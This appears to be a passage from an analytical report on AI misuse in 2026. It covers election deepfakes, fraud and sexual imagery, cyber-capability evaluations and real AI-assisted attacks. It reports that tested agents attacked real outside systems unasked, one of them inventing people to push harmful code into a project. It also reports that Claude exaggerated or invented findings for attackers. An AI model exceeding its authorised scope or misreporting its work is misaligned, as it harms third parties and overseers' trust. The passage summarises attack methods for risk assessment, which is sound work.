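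Chatbot safeguards don't seem to explain the small number of known cases. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots during 2026. The chatbots consistently challenged election conspiracies, but some still made fake election images, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). So anyone who wanted a fake image could probably have made one. Two weeks after the midterms, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still listed the technology's effectiveness among the fundamental unanswered questions.

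### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Deepfakes could do harm even if nobody believed them, because their existence gives people an excuse to reject real recordings. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend" in 2019. For example, a councillor filmed taking an envelope of cash from a builder would have had to explain it ten years ago, but could now claim that AI generated the video.

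Politicians have tried dismissing real evidence as AI-generated. In August 2024, Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport in Detroit was an AI fake, although thousands of people had been there and others had filmed it. People at the airport could easily refute his claim. The excuse is more likely to work for a recording of a private meeting, where the only witnesses have something to hide.

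Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then saw the politician's denial. The denial raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, but it had little effect when they had seen a video. The researchers did this work between 2020 and 2022, before convincing deepfake videos were common, and people may trust video less today.

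Chatbots are of limited help in checking whether a recording is genuine. Most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A user who gets an unreliable answer may believe a fake or doubt something real.

Researchers have not measured how often real evidence now fails to convince people for this reason. Voters also rejected inconvenient facts long before deepfakes existed, and the accounts that called the midterm totals implausible made no claim about AI.

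### Fraud and sexual images

Fewer than 1% of the AI researchers in the UCL survey named fraud as their greatest worry. Yet records of fraud and sexual images made without consent contain far more identifiable victims than records of political deception.

OpenAI's February report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that likely defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. The scammers advertised a fake dating service on social media to men with expensive tastes, and a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted those who clicked. Human workers using ChatGPT then pressed them for larger and larger payments. The scammers' own records suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI couldn't verify. Another group posed as law firms and US authorities and offered to recover fraud victims' money. It used ChatGPT mostly for translation.

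These scammers used paid advertisements for part of their distribution. The French agency's news sites would need thousands of readers to affect an election, but a scam can succeed with only a handful of victims. In early 2024, a single employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which deepfakes impersonated the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues.

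In one of the better national counts, the FBI's internet crime centre recorded about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million. These made up about 2% of the more than one million complaints it received and 4% of the nearly $21 billion in total losses. The true shares may well be higher, because victims who didn't realise that a voice on the telephone was synthetic wouldn't mention AI. Fraudsters would also have taken some of the $893 million without AI, so the figure doesn't measure how much AI increased losses.

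The largest figure for sexual images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that the chatbot Grok posted on X over 11 days around New Year 2026. It estimated that about three million were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in revealing clothing and did not establish who had consented, so the number of victims is unknown.

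Surveys of possible victims give a closer estimate of how common deepfake sexual abuse is. Thorn, a charity that works against child sexual abuse, asked 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 about deepfake nudes. One in eight said they knew someone who had been targeted, and about one in 17 said it had happened to them. Some victims may not have wanted to say so, and others may never have learned that an image of them existed.

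Such harm doesn't depend on reach the way propaganda's does. An image that thirty classmates see may devastate the girl in it, but it would score very low on a scale designed for influence operations.

### Why incident databases cannot give rates

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, relies mainly on news stories and submissions. Stanford University's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. That total is clearly a small selection, since the FBI had 22,000 complaints from one country in 2025.

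An incident database cannot show the rate of deepfake fraud, such as the share of people contacted by scammers who become victims. Calculating it requires the number of people contacted and a count of victims that is either complete or based on a sample with a known relation to the whole. The database has neither figure. It depends on journalists, who cover the first cloned-voice robbery in a town but probably not the fiftieth. The number of entries can therefore fall while the crime spreads, or rise because more volunteers are searching for cases.

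The entries also vary widely in scale. An editor could count a fake nude of one pupil as one incident, and a network with 8,913 false articles as either one incident or 70. These collections help show what kinds of harm have occurred. The estimates from India, Grok and the survey of young people can give proportions because the researchers began with a defined set of messages, images or people.

### Was the threat overstated, or do only the clumsy get caught?

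The low reach of known influence operations could mean that experts overestimated AI propaganda, or that investigators mostly catch careless operators and miss skilled ones.

Careless operators are overrepresented in AI companies' reports. The Russian operatives in the Peruvian case exposed themselves by having ChatGPT write their reports, and Iranian propagandists told Claude the names of their institutions. Suppose there are 100 clumsy operations and 10 skilled ones, and companies catch 80% of the clumsy ones but only 10% of the skilled ones. The companies' reports would then describe 80 clumsy operations and one skilled one. A reader would conclude that about one operation in 80 is skilled, when the actual share is one in 11.

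Even a skilled operation has trouble hiding its success, though, because it can't move a national election unless a great many people see its material. It can conceal who is behind it and how it makes the material, but researchers who study what voters receive should still come across the material itself. The Indian study found little AI content this way, and Open Measures saw election rumours that grew largely out of real events. Neither finding rules out a hidden campaign, but both make it less likely that AI content from unknown accounts has already had an enormous, unnoticed effect.

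The fear of a flood of convincing posts therefore looks overstated for the elections studied so far. The evidence is less reassuring about operations that place articles in real outlets, because an invented journalist who writes well enough may escape notice. The Iranian authors' success with small outlets suggests that there are other invented journalists who haven't been detected.

Reach is also a poor measure of operations that need only a small audience. In one of Anthropic's cases, people it linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent impersonate a real activist in conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know it wasn't him. The operators gathered about 52,000 messages and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran, where contact with an opposition group can be dangerous. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, the same rating it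 gave the French news sites that hardly anybody read.

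## Tests of how well AI models can hack

Hacking is easier to test than persuasion, and the results changed quickly in 2026. In April, one AI model could sometimes take over a small simulated company network with weak defences. By December, two newer models were taking over a better-protected one in every completed attempt. Neither network had security staff trying to stop them.

### From puzzles to company networks

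Researchers test how well AI models can hack in roughly four ways. They give a model hacking puzzles to solve, ask it to exploit a known vulnerability, ask it to find a new one in software with no known vulnerabilities, or place it in a test network that no one is defending and see whether it can reach a target.

Some tests use "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a player exploits a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 of them from four competitions. A computer can mark the answers, which makes the tests cheap to run. But every puzzle has a solution, whereas a real attacker may spend a week on a system with no usable flaw. Even the hardest puzzles test skills in isolation.

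Other tests use known flaws in real software. CyberGym contains 1,507 of them. The model reads a description of a flaw and has to write code that triggers it and crashes the program. This measures whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about, but not whether it could have found the flaw itself. Crashing a program is also well short of controlling the computer, and the model may have seen the flaw in its training data.

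Looking for "zero-days", flaws that the software's developers don't know about, is closer to what a skilled attacker does. There is no answer key, so somebody has to check whether each reported flaw is real. The number found also depends on how much the testers spend on searching. Contest organisers can provide an answer key by planting flaws themselves.

A "cyber range" is a simulated network in which an agent has to string many steps together. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", with 32 steps from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* lists what makes it easier than a real network: it has no active defenders, it lacks defensive tools that companies often use, and the model is not penalized for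 setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network instead of having to break in.

### DARPA's 2025 competition

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real open-source software to which the organisers had added flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, compared with 37% at the semi-final a year earlier. DARPA first gave the figure as 77%, because it had counted 70 planted flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

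The 86% counts every flaw found by at least one of the seven systems, and many of the flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran a fuzzer on the same software. Security teams used fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, long before language models. Under ideal conditions, the fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws.

The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer couldn't, largely because language models could read the code and work out what kind of input would reach the flaw. Reliability also mattered a great deal. The systems that came second and third both stopped working partway through the contest, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that applied the standard techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three.

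### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Unlike the elaborate systems that DARPA's finalists had built for this one purpose, Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. The company said that in a few weeks it had used the model to identify thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Its previous public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found about 500 in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The same article includes an estimate that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands".

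*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave technical details for a subset of flaws that developers had already patched. Withholding details of the rest was sensible, since attackers could have used them, but it meant that outsiders could not verify most of the reported flaws.

Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete every task in Cybench, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish the 32-step test "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 completed 16.

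Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding flaws from writing exploits for them, two abilities that Anthropic had announced together. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty is wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even a 3-month lead would be a jump.

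The evidence of a leap in finding flaws is weaker. Anthropic's partners had up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, so they would probably have found many more flaws than before even with an older model. The security start-up AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw in a chosen example is easier than searching a whole program for one, so those models might not have found the flaws themselves.

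Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a library that many programs use to transfer data, but people confirmed only one, a minor one. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems to "any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools had.

The share of confirmed reports was only one in five probably because curl had few flaws left to find. It is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Suppose a tool finds every flaw in a program but also raises four false alarms. People would confirm 20% of its reports on a program with one remaining flaw, and 96% on a neglected program with 96 flaws. Curl's maintainers said the model raised few false alarms, and the internet company Cloudflare agreed.

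Other partners were more impressed than curl's maintainer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, although the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of its penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks.

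### GPT-5.5 and the models of autumn 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, matching AISI's first result for Mythos Preview, which came from an early version of that model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

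As in the earlier example of a 20-step attack, a small improvement at each step can double how often a model completes the whole attack. If all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would need about a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and about 98.4% to finish 6 in 10.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In its set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or nearly threefold growth a year.

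Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Both solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer measure the limits of their abilities. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

On "The Last Ones", open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. The open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. By then, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, were completing nearly all 32 steps on average. The seven-month lag gives a rough value for L in the earlier model of head starts, where L is the number of months before actors without safety limits obtain a capability.

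The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. One of its test sets uses current software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no intended way in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of these 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. During the tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and a mobile device. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

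Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, succeeding at 52% of such tasks compared with 51%. A range without defenders doesn't test this skill, so Astra's rapid progress on ranges may overstate how much better it would do against a company that monitors its network.

AISI had meanwhile built harder ranges. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through it. Both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

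| Model | "The Last Ones" (weakly defended network) | "Zero Energy" (harder network) | Irregular's multi-stage scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average, never finished | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Finished 3 of 10 runs, then 6 of 10 with a newer version | – | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 runs | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nearly all steps on average | – | 37% |
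| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nearly all steps on average | Never finished | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | Finished every completed run | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | Finished all 12 runs | – |

The last column comes from Irregular's report and from scores that Anthropic published and Epoch AI collected. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 0% on the same scenarios.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on "Zero Energy" took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A set-up error had given the model a head start, no security team was watching, and the testers had switched off its safeguards. A member of the public using the ordinary version would find this harder. But at about $50 an attempt, an attacker could afford to fail against a hundred companies before getting into one.

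Models also attacked real targets during tests in 2026, though nobody had asked them to. Like OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, models under test at Anthropic and Meta entered real outside systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) notes that the testers had asked the models only to complete a security exercise. In an incident at AISI itself in July, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent invented people to support its attempt to slip harmful code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused the code. These incidents were malfunctions rather than misuse, but an agent that attacks strangers to finish an exercise could presumably do the same for a criminal who asked. They also show that misuse and malfunction can be hard to separate. AISI's testers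 had deliberately asked for hacking, switched off filters meant to prevent misuse and left internet access open, but they had not intended to harm anyone. A careless customer could end up in the same position. In AISI's later simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

### Trials with people

All these scores measure what a model can do by itself. Very few controlled trials have measured how much AI models help people hack. The research institute RAND ran the main one at AISI's request and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone then attempted three chains of hacking tasks.

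AI made little measurable difference. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but the estimates were generally too uncertain to rule out chance. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started and keep going more than it helped with the attack itself. Safeguards also hindered the people who had AI. Half of them met refusals, and 40% of that half needed three or more further attempts.

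This result was already out of date when RAND published it in May 2026. A month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent anyone could install, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas participants in the trial had had eight hours. The researchers gave it instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

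The two studies suggest that most of the change came from letting the model do the work instead of giving advice. But the second study was not a trial. RAND's researchers used the agent themselves, and they could at least tell when a process was stuck, which a true novice might not be able to do. The targets also had no active defense.

The remaining evidence is thin. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a puzzle contest with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't. Experienced teams did much better with AI and weaker teams did worse, the opposite of the tentative pattern in RAND's figures. But teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the experienced teams that used it may have been stronger to begin with. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a single novice and compared that person's result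 with the scores of 29 people from the previous year's contest. It is therefore still unclear whether AI helps beginners or experts more, and nobody in these studies used the models of autumn 2026.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders may have an advantage because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it. They also may not need the strongest model. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that in trials by UK government teams, how people organised the work mattered more than which model they used, and many models near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits, which helps attackers but also defenders, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real.

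A program also has a limited number of flaws. Suppose it has 100, and a defender uses a model to find and fix 90. If an attacker's copy of the model finds the same 90, the defender is safe from that attacker. If each search instead finds a random 90%, the attacker will probably find about nine of the remaining ten. Curl is closer to the first case, since a much stronger model found almost nothing that earlier tools had missed. But few programs have been examined nearly as closely, and each change to the code can add new flaws.

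The argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw and don't have to repair anything. Defenders are slow to repair flaws. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the AI systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws but produced only 11 patches for them.

Some of those patches were probably wrong too. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents proof of each planted flaw and asked them to fix it. People then read the 110 patches that passed the automatic checks and found that 46 were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and a few added new bugs. The agents' work cost about $340, while the human checking took two person-weeks. The agents used a model from early 2025. Newer models presumably write better patches, but someone still has to decide whether to trust them.

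Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 large organisations and found 142% more in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. A team that could only just keep up in 2025 and still worked at the same pace would have added more than two and a half months' work to its backlog in May alone. The figures don't show how many of the flaws the organisations had fixed. Companies often publish a flaw when they release the repair, so part of the rise may come from companies fixing more flaws.

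Even a correct patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it can reveal the flaw to attackers, who can then exploit it on computers that haven't been updated. A browser maker can update most of its users within days, but a small hospital may depend on equipment whose manufacturer no longer provides updates, and using AI to find flaws faster doesn't make that equipment safer.

The balance therefore probably differs between defenders. The UK's national cyber agency, the NCSC, expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that become more vulnerable. Such a divide would also help explain why most of the US security practitioners in the survey expected both large gains for defence and a near-term advantage for attackers. After the "Zero Energy" result, the NCSC said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026,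 *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Some of the organisations that most need this advice may not have the staff to follow it.

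## Records of real cyberattacks that used AI

Most criminals and spies who used AI in real attacks in 2025 and early 2026 had it write their tools. A smaller number had it carry out the break-in, and by autumn 2026 some attacks needed people mainly to choose victims and collect the proceeds. These attackers mostly used weaker models than the ones that took over AISI's test networks. In the cases it published in September 2026, Anthropic found no hacking with Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models.

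### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

The largest dataset comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The team summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use at each stage of an attack. This produced 13,873 observations.

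Of the 832 users, 574 (69%) asked Claude for help developing capabilities, nearly always malware. About 84% used Claude to avoid or weaken a target's defences. Only 54 users (6.5%) used it to move between computers in a network they had already entered. Most attackers therefore used Claude to prepare, and few used it inside a victim's systems. Some of the others may have worked inside those systems by hand or with another company's model, which Anthropic wouldn't see.

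Guru and colleagues included only the accounts Anthropic had banned that had enough detail to classify, so someone who asked two vague questions before losing access would probably not be included. The study can't show what share of hackers use AI. It also can't support the researchers' statement that the number of hackers using AI is growing, because the sample size depends on how many accounts Anthropic caught and how many of those it could classify.

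### A risk score that adds instead of multiplying

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack on a system with no weakness will fail however determined the attacker is. But Anthropic wanted to know which accounts deserved attention. Suppose a curious beginner experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that spreads by itself. The beginner might get 0 for intent, 30 for the model's contribution and 20 for potential impact. The company would ignore the account if it multiplied these scores to get 0, but somebody would look at it if the scores were added to get 50.

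Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't predict whether an attack will succeed. Equal scores can describe very different people. A committed criminal who got little useful help might score 40 for intent, 10 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, which also makes 50. An account that scores 80 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 40.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. Suppose that 400 low-risk and 400 higher-risk attackers use Claude in each half-year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 200 of the low-risk attackers and 100 of the higher-risk ones, so a third of the accounts it catches are higher-risk. It then gets better at spotting live break-ins, and in the second half it catches 255 higher-risk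 attackers and again 200 low-risk ones. The higher-risk share rises to 56%, even though the attackers haven't changed.

Better detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk accounts, relative to other accounts. That would be a large improvement for six months, but the study provides no detection rates that would rule it out. The score also counts the model's contribution, so a person doing the same things with a better model could get a higher rating. That would be a real increase in danger, but it wouldn't mean that attackers had become more ambitious.

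The kinds of help people sought also changed. Developing malware and other capabilities became 12% less common and phishing 8.6% less common, while searching a victim's network for user accounts became 8.9% more common. People may have moved from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but Anthropic may also have improved at detecting live attacks, which would produce the same pattern.

The number of techniques someone used predicted their risk score poorly. The typical user used 16, and several low-risk users used more than 30. Guru and colleagues describe only one attacker as reaching the maximum score of 100, and that attacker used 30. The attacker stood out because their setup let Claude link the techniques together and carry them out with little supervision.

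### Four campaigns, from least to most autonomous

That attacker was a Chinese state-sponsored group, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described an extortionist who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The September 2026 report added a Russian espionage group and several data thieves who Anthropic suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective. The table orders these campaigns roughly by how much of the work the AI did without human direction.

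| Attackers and date of report | Targets | Speed | What people still decided | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist, August 2025 | At least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies | All 17 in about a month | The aims and preferred methods, with direction throughout | Theft of medical, financial and government records, and ransom demands of $75,000 to more than $500,000 |
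| Russian espionage group, September 2026 | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Automatic rebuilding of malware after detection | Each target, and changes to the automated routines | Theft of email from at least eight organisations, drone software and over 300,000 identity records |
| Chinese state-sponsored group, November 2025 | About 30 technology companies, banks and other financial firms, chemical makers and government agencies | Often several requests a second at the peak | Targets, and about four to six important approvals per campaign | A handful of successful break-ins, with theft of private data |
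| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, September 2026 | Software providers and their customers, an airline and an energy company | About three hours from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems | Mainly targets, how to make money, and what to do with the results | More than a terabyte stolen from one company, including millions of payment card records |

The extortionist threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them as many ransomware gangs do. Claude selected which data to steal and analyzed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Anthropic reported the demands but not whether anyone paid, so we can't tell from the demands how much the victims lost.

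Anthropic's descriptions of this campaign also show how loosely people use the word "autonomous". In August 2025 the company said Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions". In November, when contrasting the case with the Chinese one, it said that people had remained "very much in the loop". Read separately, the two reports give quite different impressions, but both can be true if the extortionist set the aims and watched the work while Claude chose the means.

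Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the Chinese campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The person's role was more important than those few minutes suggest, because the break-in would not have happened without the approval. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take.

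The attackers also had to check Claude's work, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attackers are known to have broken into only a handful of about 30 targets, but Anthropic stopped the campaign, so we can't tell how many more break-ins would have followed.

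The Russian group's methods and targets matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that earlier public reports had linked to Russian espionage. A person chose each target, but AI did much of the routine work, including rewriting malware once security products could recognise it, which used to take attackers a lot of time. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, changed it until they no longer did. Defenders can then spend days producing a protection that lasts only hours, though Anthropic wrote only that capable attackers could now outpace such defences "at least in theory".

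The harm from espionage is hard to measure because stolen information has no price as obvious as a ransom. The group stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts. The stolen drone plans could lead to deaths in Ukraine. The group also took the registry data of more than half a million companies from a North African government authority.

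The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates worked fastest. In one case they broke into a software provider and used it to take data from about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of access credentials belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Some of their successes may have been smaller than they sounded. For example, they claimed that they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but this claim could help them extort money even if it was false.

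We also don't know how much ShinyHunters would have stolen without AI. The group was already known for very large thefts, and a record of a crime shows the total harm but not how much AI added to it.

### Autonomy and harm

Attacks in which AI acts more autonomously aren't always more harmful. Anthropic says a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reported. Autonomy mostly affects how many victims one attacker can handle, while the damage to each victim depends on what the attacker finds in their systems and does with it.

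A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included about 140,000 records that revealed people's political opinions. The activist combined stolen material with data from earlier leaks and published a search engine on the dark web that let anyone search by name for people associated with a political movement.

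Another case involved a Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates. It had Claude search security products for flaws around the clock, including when the members were away. One of these automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group targeted about 50 organisations around the world but did its hands-on work only against victims in China. It broke into an education company and a retailer, and took citizens' names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

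AI carried out or coordinated attacks in most of the hacking operations in the September report, but only 6.5% of the accounts in the study of 832 used it to move through a victim's network. This apparent conflict arises because the September report covers Anthropic's most notable cases. The periods also overlap only partly. Neither finding measures what share of attacks worldwide are autonomous.

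### What Google found

Anthropic sees what people do with Claude. Google can also see attacks from the victim's side, because its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins and may find traces of any company's model.

Google's threat reports describe attackers relying more and more on AI. Until January 2025, Google had seen them use its Gemini models mostly to work more productively. That November, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. In February 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still emphasised productivity, but by May Google was describing "industrial-scale" use.

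In September, a Google report described an attacker who broke into one organisation's cloud systems and had AI agents steal thousands of credentials from there in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. But Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, notes that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. Anthropic, by contrast, reported that month on attacks that had run for hours or days with minimal supervision. The two companies may define full autonomy differently, since people had chosen the targets in Anthropic's cases.

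Google reported its first fully automated case on 16 November. Its investigators found a system they called exploit_agent on a server that the system's operator had left exposed. The system used several AI models to study new security patches, work out which flaws the patches fixed and attack computers that hadn't installed them. Stolen data on the server suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google didn't name a group or state.

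Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the attack as running "end-to-end" without a person, but he quotes Google as saying only that the attackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Someone still had to build the system, give it access to AI models and start it, and presumably decide what to do with the stolen data. Even so, the attack was clearly more automated than the Chinese campaign a year earlier, in which a person had to approve each move from looking for weaknesses to using them.

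Attacks like this are fast, but Google found that autonomous systems left a lot of traces, which makes them easier to detect. This fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. A company that monitors its network may therefore still catch these attacks, but a school with no security staff probably won't.

Many AI-written exploits don't work. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws. Within days, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared, but most were useless and had probably been written by AI. Still, a few working exploits can be enough to do damage. When two flaws in PaperCut's printer management software became public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after the announcement, attackers hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise,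 which tracks attacks across the internet, believes the attackers had also used language models. An organisation that installs updates once a month would have fixed the flaws too late.

Google also counts the zero-days that attackers exploit. The count averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026, then rose to 22 in August 2026. This is a more useful measure than a change in wording from one report to the next, but it includes attacks made without AI, and a single month may be unusual. Better detection could also have raised the count, as with Anthropic's risk scores.

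The telecoms company Verizon publishes a widely read annual report on data breaches. Anthropic supplied the 2026 edition with 11 months of the data that Guru and colleagues later extended to 12, so the report is not a fully independent third source on attacks that used AI.

### Is AI still only speeding up old methods?

In October 2025, OpenAI judged that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. A year later, its judgment about old methods mostly still holds. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of the attacks it described depended on an entirely new technique. Attackers still got in with stolen passwords, deceptive emails and unpatched software.

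These cases weaken the claim that AI only makes attackers faster. The Chinese-speaking group's automated search found possible new flaws, though the way of exploiting them was familiar. The activist also used a previously undocumented flaw against at least four websites. More importantly, one person could now run attacks that had needed a team. This can mean more attacks, and it makes little difference to the victims whether the technique is new.

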